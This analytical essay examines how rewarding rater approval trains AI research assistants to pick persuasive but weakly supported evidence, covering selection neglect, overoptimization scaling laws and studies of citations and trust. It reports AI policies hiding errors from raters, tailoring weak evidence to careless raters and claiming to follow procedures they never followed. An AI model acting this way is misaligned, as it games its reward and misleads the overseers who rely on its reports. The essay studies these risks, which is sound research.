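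The limit on harm is less reassuring than it sounds for two reasons. First, a rater who does no worse than with no evidence can still score far below what good evidence would have allowed, as in the basic case, where the rater scores 0 instead of 30. Second, the limit assumes the answers stay the same, but training can change them. Suppose rewarding approval leads the policy to favour answers that are easy to defend, and the number of right answers falls from 30 to 20 in 100. With a checking cost of 0.1, a rater who sees the policy's evidence scores 17.8, while the same rater would have scored 20 with the original answers and no evidence.

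### What happens when the rater forgets that someone chose the evidence

*Selection neglect* means judging evidence as if it were a fair sample, ignoring that someone chose it. In the most extreme version, the rater trusts convincing evidence equally no matter how often the policy produces it. In the basic case, the policy can then attach convincing evidence to all 100 answers. The rater approves all of them, 30 correct and 70 wrong, and scores 30 − 70 = −40. The rater would score 0 by ignoring the evidence.

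A less extreme rater can make the same mistake while doing the arithmetic properly. Suppose that a page picked at random supports a right answer 80% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. The policy reads several such pages and quotes a supporting one if it finds any. The rater treats the quotation as a random pick and calculates

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

This is above 50%, so the rater approves. The calculation is correct if the policy read only one page. If it read more, the quotation is weaker evidence than the rater thinks:

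| Pages the policy reads | Right answers with a supporting quotation | Wrong answers with a supporting quotation | Real chance that a quoted answer is right | Score of a rater with selection neglect | Score of a rater who allows for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 14 | 63% | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 53% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 29.8 | 34.2 | 47% | −4.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 47.1 | 39% | −17.1 | 0 |
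| 10 | 30 | 62.5 | 32% | −32.5 | 0 |

The two raters act the same way until the policy reads three pages. From then on, the rater who accounts for how the evidence was selected rejects every answer that rests on a single supporting quotation. The other rater keeps approving these answers, and their payoff falls further below zero as the policy reads more pages.

The two raters also train the policy to read different amounts. With the rater who allows for selection, the policy gets the most approval by reading two pages, and if it reads more, it must show more of what it found to get any approval. Reading more always increases approval from the rater with selection neglect, because the policy has more chances to find something that supports a wrong answer.

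Being able to check doesn't fully protect a rater with selection neglect. If each check deducts 0.1 points, this rater approves an answer unchecked only when they believe it has at least a 90% chance of being right. One supporting quotation gives 63% and two give 87%, so the rater would check. Three give 96%, so the rater approves without checking. If the policy reads ten pages per question, it can find three supporting pages for almost all the right answers and for about 22.6 of the 70 wrong ones. About 43% of the unchecked approvals are then wrong, compared with 10% for a rater who knows the pattern. After deductions for checking the answers with only one or two supporting quotations, the rater scores about 3.5 points. With no evidence, the same rater would have checked everything and scored 20.

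Here the policy's evidence gives the rater a wrong belief, and that belief leads the rater to skip the check that would have corrected it.

The receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment made a closely related mistake when they weren't suspicious enough about what senders had withheld. Even a careful person can easily make this mistake. A rater who sees three quotations can't directly tell whether the policy read three pages or 30, and Bayes' rule gives very different results in the two cases.

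### Answers that contain many claims

A long report may make dozens of claims, and one piece of evidence can bear on several of them. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies persuasion about n yes-or-no facts. The receiver scores a point for each fact guessed correctly. The sender, an AI that knows all the facts, scores a point each time the receiver guesses "yes". As before, the receiver knows the sender's pattern and updates correctly.

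Let R₀ be the receiver's average score from starting beliefs alone, and R the score when the sender uses a pattern that is best for itself. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

R ≤ (n + R₀) / 2

Guessing from starting beliefs gets at least half the facts right on average, so R₀ is at least n/2 and R is therefore at most 3/2 times R₀.

The proof starts from a conflict of interest. If a fact is really "no", a guess of "yes" scores for the sender and a guess of "no" scores for the receiver, so only one of them can score. If the fact is "yes", they can score at most two points in total. Their combined score is therefore at most n plus the average number of "yes" facts, and the more points the sender is sure of, the fewer remain for the receiver.

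The next step is to show that the sender can always win a fair amount. The sender can draw a second, made-up set of facts from the same probabilities as the real one and show the receiver both sets without saying which is real. Wherever at least one set has "yes", the receiver finds "yes" at least as likely as "no" and can guess it. The sender's best pattern must do at least as well as this, and subtracting this guaranteed score from the combined maximum gives the limit on R.

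The limit is a ceiling on how much the receiver can benefit. It is easy to misread as a promise that the receiver will do well, because the title refers to guarantees and 3/2 sounds like a large improvement. Suppose a report contains ten claims, and a rater could judge seven correctly from starting beliefs alone. Full information would raise this to ten. Under the bound, evidence chosen by a sender with these interests can raise it to at most 8.5, so the rater always misses at least half of the possible gain. The only guarantee is that the rater will do no worse than the seven they could judge correctly without any evidence.

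If the facts are independent, the receiver gains nothing, because the sender can use the prosecutor's pattern on each fact separately. With a single fact that is true 30% of the time, the receiver guesses correctly 70% of the time with or without the evidence, as in the basic case. If the facts are nearly independent, the gain is small.

Links between facts can help the receiver, because evidence that raises belief in one claim may reveal something about another. Yachbes and Tardos construct an example with six linked facts in which the receiver's score rises about 26%, from 3.1 to 3.9. They don't know whether any case reaches the full 50%.

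The model leaves out checking, and its sender wants a "yes" on every fact, so the numbers don't transfer directly to cited reports. But they suggest that length alone does little to protect a rater when a report makes many unrelated claims.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

A rater who judges a research agent's final answer sees very little of the searching and reading behind it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for training on human feedback in general. The policy has access to everything it does, while the rater sees only part of it and forms a belief about the rest. Training then favours the behaviour that looks best given that belief, which may not be the best behaviour.

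Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways that training on rater approval can go wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy makes raters overestimate its work more than they otherwise would, and earns more reward as a result. In *overjustification*, the policy makes raters underestimate its work less, but does worse work to achieve this. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work was done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

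Lang and colleagues prove a result that holds when the policy's actions fully determine what the rater sees. If a policy looks best to raters but isn't, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that raters don't rank highest. In a cited answer, leaving out a contrary page would be deceptive inflation. Filling a report with references for obvious claims, at the expense of the question the user cares about, would be overjustification.

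Their main example is a software assistant that has to install two packages. It can run a command that hides error messages, and the rater sees only the log. If the second package doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. A rater who thinks hidden errors are unlikely will reward hiding them. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and a rater who is too suspicious of silence rewards the assistant for printing a long log that nobody wants to read. So more suspicion isn't always better, and the right amount can depend on the policy. In simulations, the assistant's behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted in the first example, and with four exceptions in the second.

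Lang and colleagues also consider a case they call unrealistic, in which the rater knows exactly which policy produced the work and reasons perfectly. The rater's estimates are then right on average, and the gap between apparent and real performance disappears. This result is consistent with the prosecutor's success. The judge's beliefs are also right on average, but the prosecutor gains because her verdict switches to guilty when her estimate of guilt reaches 50%. Lang and colleagues instead assume that reward changes smoothly with the rater's estimate.

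One possible remedy is for the training system to model what the rater could see. In four small tests with simulated raters, this led to the truly best policy three times, while ordinary training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck.

Even a perfect model of the rater may not be enough. If two courses of action look identical to a rater, we can't tell from their choices which one they would prefer if they could see the difference. For example, an answer from a policy that found no contrary evidence can look exactly like one from a policy that found some and left it out. More ratings of the same kind won't distinguish the two policies, so someone has to see more of the work. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing cheap ratings based on a partial view with expensive ones based on a full view, or letting raters question the policy about what it did.

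A model's own account of its work may not give the rater the missing information. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, asked six models to open files one at a time, and under the default instructions none of them did. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, promised to follow the procedure in all ten of its sessions but never did. Nine people who read only the text of the responses failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied, although the log of the models' actions showed which sessions those were.

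Shin argues that such a gap is inevitable when training rewards text without observing actions. The experiments are better evidence that the gap exists than that it is inevitable, because a model can ignore an instruction for reasons unrelated to how its developers rewarded it. Compliance rose from 0% to about 75% when Shin removed the tools that let models delegate the reading, so the available shortcuts clearly mattered. The models Shin tested are also no longer current. Whatever the cause of the gap, the rater faces the same difficulty. Any claim that the policy consulted every relevant source is part of the output the policy learned to produce, so the rater needs the search record to confirm it.

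## How optimization strength, the choice of evidence and knowledge of the rater enlarge the effect

A rater who sees only the evidence the policy chose will approve some unsupported answers under any training method. The number depends on how hard the developers optimize, how many passages the policy can choose from, and how well the policy or its reward model predicts what a given rater will approve.

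### What best-of-n selects for

Suppose the reward model's score for each candidate answer is the sum of true support, which is how well the evidence actually supports the answer, and surface appeal, which is whatever else makes the evidence convincing. Assume that the two are unrelated and that each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Let a(n) be the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for n = 4 and 2.34 for n = 64. The sum of the two parts has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages a(n) × √2. Both parts have the same spread, so each supplies half of this:

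average gain in true support = a(n) / √2

Support and surface appeal therefore rise equally, by about 0.73 standard deviations in the best of 4 and about 1.66 in the best of 64.

These gains can be turned into verdicts by adding a cut-off. Suppose an expert finds verified support when true support is above 1, while raters approve when the total score is above 1:

| Candidates | Gain in true support | Approved | Verified support | Approval gap (points) | Unsupported answers that raters approve |
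|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24.0% | 15.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 66.6% | 37.3% | 29.3 | 54% |
| 16 | 1.25 | 98.8% | 61.9% | 36.9 | 97% |
| 64 | 1.66 | 100.0% | 80.2% | 19.8 | 100% |

Verified support improves in every row, and a developer who goes from one candidate to 64 gets five times as many well-supported answers. But approval rises faster, and by best-of-16 raters approve nearly every answer, supported or not, so their approval is almost useless for telling which answers are good. The approval gap then narrows, because approval can't go above 100% and support is still rising. The gap can therefore shrink even when raters no longer catch any mistakes.

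The gain is split equally because the two parts have equal spreads. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the general rule that independent, normally distributed parts share the gain in proportion to their variances. If surface appeal has twice the standard deviation of support, its variance is four times as large, and support gets only a fifth of the gain. The best of 64 answers then has 1.05 standard deviations of extra support and, in the same units, 4.19 of extra appeal. As long as the two parts are independent and normal, stronger selection still increases support, but it also makes the score more misleading.

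### When support stalls or falls

Both assumptions can fail. Suppose for now that independence holds, but that one passage in 1,000 is more convincing than every ordinary passage even though its true support is only average. The other passages behave as before.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one is a freak | Average gain in true support |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.72 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 1.55 |
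| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Outliers hardly affect which answer is chosen from 64 candidates. With 10,000 candidates, an outlier is chosen almost every time, and the chosen answers are no better supported than answers picked at random. A developer who tested the system with 64 candidates would have seen almost no sign of this problem.

Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of the result in the table. They treat the reward as true value plus an independent error and keep only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of the kept outputs falls back to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises.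 If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the kept outputs rises without limit.

A KL penalty, the usual way to keep a policy close to the starting model, may not help. Suppose the reward model scores answers that quote a freak passage 1,000 points above average, and training raises the share of such answers from one in a million to one in 100. The average reward rises by about ten points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4 and 3.2 for best-of-64. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They don't claim that training will find such a policy, and think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together.

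A different penalty may do better. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with the Rényi divergence, another measure of distance, which limits how far training can raise the probability of rare, extremely high-scoring outputs. This prevents unlimited inflation of the reward, provided that the tail isn't too heavy. Capping the reward also works for reinforcement learning. DR Tulu's rubric score, for example, can't exceed 1, so no single passage can dominate the average. Best-of-n benefits much less from a cap because it uses only the ranking of the candidates, and squeezing all the scores into a narrow range doesn't change which one ranks first.

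Kwa and colleagues examined whether two open reward models are heavy-tailed. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were close to a normal distribution, and a search for inputs with extreme scores found none high enough to offset the KL penalty. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. These results are mildly reassuring, but the search couldn't cover every possible text, and neither model was judging quotations chosen from the web.

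Independence looks like the weaker assumption. Convincing passages may be less well supported than dull ones, because careful sources add qualifications. A shop's timetable lists holiday closures and an expiry date, while a newspaper profile simply says "open seven days a week". To see how much this matters, let s be the standard deviation of surface appeal, keep that of support at 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then

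average gain in true support = a(n) × (1 + ρs) / √(1 + s² + 2ρs)

Support falls when 1 + ρs is negative, that is, when ρ is below −1/s. Because a correlation cannot be below −1, this can happen only if appeal varies more than support (s > 1). If they vary equally, a negative correlation slows the rise in support but cannot make support fall. If appeal varies twice as much, support does not change at a correlation of −0.5. At −0.8, it falls by 0.46 standard deviations for the best of 4 and by 1.05 for the best of 64.

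Rating errors can do damage even when they average to zero. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the reward is right on average at every level of true value, but the errors are confined to outputs of middling value. Applied to evidence, this would mean that raters score excellent and terrible passages accurately but can score middling ones much too high or much too low. Under strong selection, nearly all the winners are middling passages with a large positive error, because those are far more common than passages good enough to deserve the same score. Support then levels off, however many candidates the developers add.

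### What experiments on overoptimization found

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, optimized a policy against a proxy, and measured how the gold score changed.

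They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original. For best-of-n the divergence has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With R as the gain in gold score, two curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. β depends on the method and the reward model. So does α for best-of-n, but under reinforcement learning α was nearly the same for reward models of every size. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n would raise the gold score by 0.64 at n = 4, by a peak of 1.00 near n = 150, and by only 0.66 at n = 60,000, while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then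 tested it at 60,000, so its fit there was a prediction.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons led to better gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty had only the same effect as early stopping, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

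A larger policy did not overoptimize more. When the researchers replaced a policy of 1.2 billion parameters with one of six billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is weak evidence against the expectation that more capable models will make the problem worse, which Nakano and colleagues expressed for cherry-picked references. The evidence is weak because the comparison covered two sizes of an old model family, and neither could manipulate a reward model deliberately.

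In these curves, the gold model stands in for the rater, so a falling gold score means that raters would like the answers less. The curves don't measure the gap between approval and verified support. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that overoptimization can also come from a mismatch between the labels and what people really want, as when raters choose options that only appear to match their intent, but its experiments leave this source out. If a policy learned to get undeserved high scores from the gold model, the experiment would record that as a success.

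The researchers estimated that dividing the same total optimization into k rounds, and training a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by β × d × log k. This estimate assumes, among other simplifications, that α and β stay constant from round to round. Fresh ratings reduce the loss that β describes, but they don't reduce the share of selection that goes to noise, and they can't correct a mistake that the raters keep making.

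Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curves. Many developers now train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that these methods also overoptimize, and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits them when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for answer length did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse.

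The cause of the downturn is less settled. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, as in the example with normally distributed errors, there should be no downturn. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, because outputs that exploit a reward model's mistakes may also have features that people dislike. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to answers drifting away from the kind the reward model was trained on, which is compatible with Kwa and colleagues' explanation.

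Ratings also limit how much optimization is worth doing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n up to 8,192. In their theoretical model, the gain in gold reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K the allowed divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Optimizing beyond what the comparisons support brings no further gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Because of the logarithm, extra ratings help slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling that they set by less than 40%.

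The measured peaks followed the square root of log M closely, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels. But that noise was random, unlike the errors of raters who are all misled by the same kind of passage. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their law with human preferences.

### WebGPT and GopherCite under stronger selection

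Raters preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to the imitation-trained model's 68% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 points on the reward model's scale. They preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers 58% of the time, a lead of about 0.32 points. A second reward model, trained on separate data, predicted raters' preferences for best-of-n answers well up to n = 64, so OpenAI saw no sign that raters were turning against the more heavily selected answers. However, these preferences don't measure whether verified support improved as much as rater approval.

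Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-n did better. One concerns the choice of evidence. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model scores what it found with the benefit of hindsight. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-n brought little benefit. Both methods optimize against the same reward model, and reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more alike, so best-of-n has less variety to choose from.

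GopherCite's results point the same way on short factual questions but not on longer explanations:

| Share of answers that raters found plausible and supported | One answer | Best of several |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, fine-tuned model | 50% | 80% (n = 64) |
| Natural Questions, with reinforcement learning | 61% | 75% (n = 64) |
| ELI5, fine-tuned model | 36% | 58% (n = 64) |
| ELI5, with reinforcement learning | 46% | 67% (n = 16) |

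The last row uses 16 candidates because DeepMind found that this number worked best there. When Menick and colleagues separated the plausibility and support ratings, the share of plausible ELI5 answers fell as the model trained with reinforcement learning drew more candidates. The reward model was increasingly selecting answers that raters thought were poor replies to the question. One of GopherCite's published answers shows what such a reply can look like. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, the system answered that strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a page that contained this exact claim. Raters marked the answer supported but not plausible.

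This decline resembles the curves from OpenAI's experiments, and there is little other evidence of overoptimization in systems that quote their sources. Its size is uncertain because the test covered only 121 questions and the combined rating had margins of error of about seven points. The failure is also less worrying because the raters noticed it, whereas evidence that fooled them would have appeared as an improvement.

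### A larger pool of evidence

Selecting from many candidates has less effect if they resemble each other. Suppose half the variance in both support and surface appeal comes from which page the policy uses, and half from what it does with that page. Selecting from 64 answers based on a single page then raises support by 1.17 standard deviations, compared with 1.66 if every answer uses a different page. Surface appeal changes by the same amounts. GopherCite spread its candidates over several search results, and WebGPT could visit different websites on each attempt, so both systems selected among pages as well as wordings.

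Whether a larger pool helps or harms depends on what it adds. For many questions only one or two sources really settle the matter, while any number of pages mention it in passing. Suppose one passage in the pool is authoritative, such as the shop's own timetable, and raters find it more convincing than an average passage by two standard deviations. The other passages don't support the answer, and their appeal varies independently along a normal curve. The authoritative passage is the most convincing one in the pool only if every rival falls below it, which has a probability of 0.977 for each:

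| Rival passages | Chance that the authoritative passage is the most convincing |
|---|---|
| 10 | 79% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 100 | 10% |

The rater has the same preferences in every row and strongly favours the authoritative passage over a typical rival. The policy still presents a worse passage nine times in ten when it can search through 100 rivals.

The result reverses if the number of good passages grows with the pool. Suppose the pool contains one good passage for every ten rivals, and that appeal varies within both groups but averages two standard deviations higher among the good passages. With one good passage and ten rivals, the good one leads the most appealing rival by about 0.5 standard deviations on average. With ten good passages and 100 rivals, the most appealing good passage leads by about 1.0. Well-documented questions may be like this, and for them a wider search would improve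 the policy's evidence. The danger is greatest when reliable sources are scarce and loosely related text is plentiful.

A wider search also makes it easier to defend wrong answers. In the earlier example of a rater with selection neglect, the number of wrong answers with a supporting quotation more than quadrupled when the policy read ten pages instead of one. There, as here, having more to choose from was enough, and the policy needed no skill in writing or argument.

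### Predicting what convinces a rater

So far we have assumed that the policy or its reward model has exact information about how convincing each passage will be. In practice it has to predict this, and better predictions can enlarge the effect even if the pool and the number of candidates stay the same.

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, studied this with English reading exams. Each question had one right answer and three wrong ones that teachers had designed to be plausible. For each answer, software chose the sentence from the passage that would best convince a "judge", a language model trained to answer such questions. People then saw only the question, the possible answers and that sentence.

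| How the sentence was chosen | People picked the answer when it was right | People picked the answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Closest match in word meaning | 74.2% | 24.7% |
| Trying every sentence on the judge | 68.4% | 28.4% |
| A model trained to predict the judge | 74.6% | 31.1% |
| Other people chose it | 75.1% | 30.4% |

Showing people a single genuine sentence, picked to convince a machine judge, roughly doubled how often they chose a given wrong answer. The judge was weak, with 65% accuracy on the full passages against an estimated ceiling of about 95% for people, yet the sentences that convinced it persuaded people about as well as sentences chosen by other people. A reward model can therefore be a useful guide to what persuades humans even if its reading comprehension is much worse than theirs.

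The comparison with word matching is the most informative one for supported answers. Replacing word matching with a model that predicts the judge made almost no difference for right answers, where word matching already found the relevant sentence. For wrong answers, the rate rose from 24.7% to 31.1%. This fits the idea that good evidence is easy to find without knowing much about the rater, while defending a wrong answer takes more insight into what the rater will accept. The results were more even on a second set of exams, based on dialogues, where the better methods helped both right and wrong answers, although the method that was most successful with wrong answers was not the best for right ones. Each test used only 100 questions, and on both exams people still chose right answers far more often than wrong ones.

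Evidence found by testing every sentence on the judge model persuaded people less than evidence picked by a model trained to predict the judge, at least on the first set of exams. Perez and colleagues suggest that an exhaustive search sometimes finds a sentence that exploits a quirk of the judge that people don't share. A model that learns the judge's general tendencies can't easily predict such quirks, so it picks sentences with wider appeal. Overoptimizing against one reward model can likewise produce answers that suit its quirks but persuade people less. Removing those quirks, for instance by training on more ratings, makes the reward model match raters more closely, including in their mistakes.

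Raters also differ in taste, and a policy that can tell them apart can use those differences. In the normal example, suppose that half the variance of surface appeal comes from features that all raters like and half from personal taste. A reward model that predicts only the average rater's response can't select for personal taste, so the best of 64 candidates gains 1.91 standard deviations of support and 0.96 units of appeal. If the model can also predict the individual rater's taste, the gain in support falls to 1.66 and the gain in appeal rises to 1.66. Predicting individual taste therefore shifts part of the selection from support to appeal, even with the same number of candidates and pages.

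The effect can be larger when some raters check and others don't. In the opening-hours example, the old newspaper profile earned more approval than the shop's timetable if raters checked less than a third of the time. Suppose half of the raters check 60% of answers and the other half 10%. On average they check 35%, just above the threshold, so a policy that can't tell them apart does best by showing everyone the timetable. A policy that can tell them apart shows the timetable to the careful raters and the profile to the careless ones:

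| | Average approval | Verified support |
|---|---|---|
| Same passage for every rater | 70.5% | 90% |
| Passage chosen to suit the rater | 81% | 60% |

Approval rises by more than ten points while verified support falls by 30. The careful raters notice nothing, because they still get the timetable. A developer who tested the system only with careful people would conclude that it was working well.

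WebGPT and GopherCite had little opportunity to tailor evidence to individual raters. Their reward models received the question and the supported answer but no information about the rater, so they could at most learn to link certain questions with certain reactions. A system trained on the reactions of its own users has more to learn from, since a user's messages can reveal what they already believe and how closely they read. Judging by the debate experiments on COVID-19 claims, knowing a user's prior beliefs would be useful even without other information.

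The effect of current models' greater skill at predicting and persuading people is harder to quantify for cited answers. In the conversations studied in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, truth gave a smaller advantage when models tried to persuade people than when humans did. If that also holds for evidence, surface appeal varies more relative to support when a capable model chooses the passages, and less of the gain from selection is in support. But the models in those conversations could argue freely. A policy that must quote word for word can use its knowledge of the rater only to choose among passages that someone else wrote, unless it also controls the answer around them.

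## Whether raters check evidence, and what checking costs

Knowing the rater helps a policy win approval with weak evidence only if the rater rewards weak evidence. People judging a cited answer may respond to how many citations it has, what kinds of sources it uses, or whether the sources support the claims. They can count citations at a glance, but they have to read at least part of each source to judge whether it supports a claim.

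### What users reward when they compare cited answers

The largest set of such judgments comes from a public website where anyone could ask two unnamed models with web search a question and vote for the better answer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, collected over seven weeks from people in 136 countries.

They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which turns scores into probabilities with the same formula as WebGPT's reward model. An answer's score depends on which model wrote the answer and on features such as its length and number of citations. Each feature's coefficient is the lead an answer gains by being one unit ahead on that feature. The researchers normalized the differences, so a unit isn't one word or one citation. The last column below converts each coefficient into a win rate for an answer that is one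 unit ahead and otherwise evenly matched:

| What the answer has more of | Coefficient | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.334 | 58% |
| Citations of any kind | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claims | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claims | 0.273 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict their claims | No significant effect | – |

The figures for supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations come from a sample of about 800 conversations. Software downloaded the cited pages, and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and labelled how each page related to its claim. Human experts validated some of the labels.

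Users favoured answers with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly as answers with more supporting ones, as expected if they rarely opened the sources. Contradicting citations should have put off users who read them. The analysis found no clear sign of this, though a sample this size could miss a moderate effect.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are only correlations. Longer answers have room for more citations of every kind, and users like longer answers, so length may explain part of both coefficients. The labels are also crude. Gemini could label a page as supporting, contradicting or "completely irrelevant", so no label fitted a page that was on the right subject but didn't establish the claim. When the researchers read some of the cases labelled irrelevant, they found invented connections, but also loosely related sources and claims that went slightly beyond what the source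 said. A user might reasonably value some of those pages as background reading.

A reward model trained on these votes could still learn the correlation, whatever its cause. The policy would then gain about as much reward from adding a loosely related page as from finding one that supports the claim, and loosely related pages are usually easier to find. Miroyan and colleagues suggest training reward models on their data, but they propose combining users' preferences with objective measures such as whether citations match their claims.

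The kind of source mattered less than the number of citations. Users slightly preferred answers that cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow (0.073), community sites and blogs (0.061) and social media (0.057), and slightly disliked answers that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). The researchers found sensible reasons for the dislike of Wikipedia in some of the rejected answers, where its articles were often too long and broad for the question, or out of date when the user wanted recent news.

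The number of citations mattered most when users asked for an analysis and had no significant effect when they asked for guidance, such as help with debugging. Perhaps this is because people can test debugging advice by trying it, but can't test an analysis that way.

Users' votes were informative but noisy. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some disagreement is natural because only the user knew why they had asked the question.

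### Whether random citations raise trust

An experiment can separate the effect of citations from that of the rest of an answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had about 300 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT, cut to three sentences. Participants saw no citations, one per answer or five per answer. Some of those who saw citations got links from a search for the answer itself, and others got links from other people's questions. Each citation appeared only as a number until the participant moved the mouse over it to see the web address.

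Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. Search Arena's users preferred answers with more citations, but they saw two answers side by side and could compare how many citations each had.

In a regression that controlled for participants' demographics, relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points, and making the citations random reduced that gain by about 0.27, leaving an estimated gain of about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but the first two estimates each have a standard error of about 0.09, so random citations may have added nothing. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

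Random citations lowered trust by a surprising amount. A random citation looked the same as a relevant one until someone moved the mouse over it, and participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (about 10%). Even if each discovery of a random citation had lowered that answer's rating by two points, the average would have fallen by only about 0.2. Chance differences between the groups probably explain some of the gap in trust.

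Participants gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. Checking may have revealed problems, or people may have checked the answers they already doubted. The researchers didn't assign anyone to check at random, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Ding and colleagues favour the idea that doubt leads to checking, because they think of trust as a willingness to leave something unmonitored. Their data give this some support, because people who found a random citation didn't rate the next few answers lower, as they should have if the discovery had damaged their trust in the chatbot. The discovery may still have lowered the rating of the answer itself. Answers with random citations that people checked averaged 7.55, slightly below the average for answers without citations, though the gap could be due to chance.

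These participants trusted the chatbot about as much after seeing it cite irrelevant pages, as their steady later ratings show. The threat of a check may therefore do little to discourage such citations.

### Usefulness and support in AI search engines

An answer can also impress people who can't see its citations. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) audited four AI search engines on 1,450 questions each. Annotators first rated how useful each answer was while its citations were hidden, then saw the citations and judged whether they supported the answer's sentences.

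| System (early 2023) | Sentences fully supported | Citations that support their sentence | Perceived usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

Usefulness had a correlation of −0.96 with the share of citations that supported their sentence, and −0.53 with the share of sentences that were fully supported. These figures match the correlations between the four systems' averages, so each is based on only four data points. The weaker correlation is negative only because of YouChat, which cited very little. Without YouChat, it is about +0.96.

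Liu and colleagues think copying was the cause. Bing Chat stayed close to the wording of its sources, so its citations usually supported what it said, but the copied sentences didn't always answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it repeated claims about biological evolution from two web pages and cited them correctly. YouChat gave a fluent, relevant answer with no citations. The researchers expect that developers can build systems whose answers are both well supported and useful.

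The audit shows that people can find an answer useful even when much of it lacks support. It doesn't show that citations misled them, because they hadn't seen any citations when they rated usefulness. The audited systems are also long out of date.

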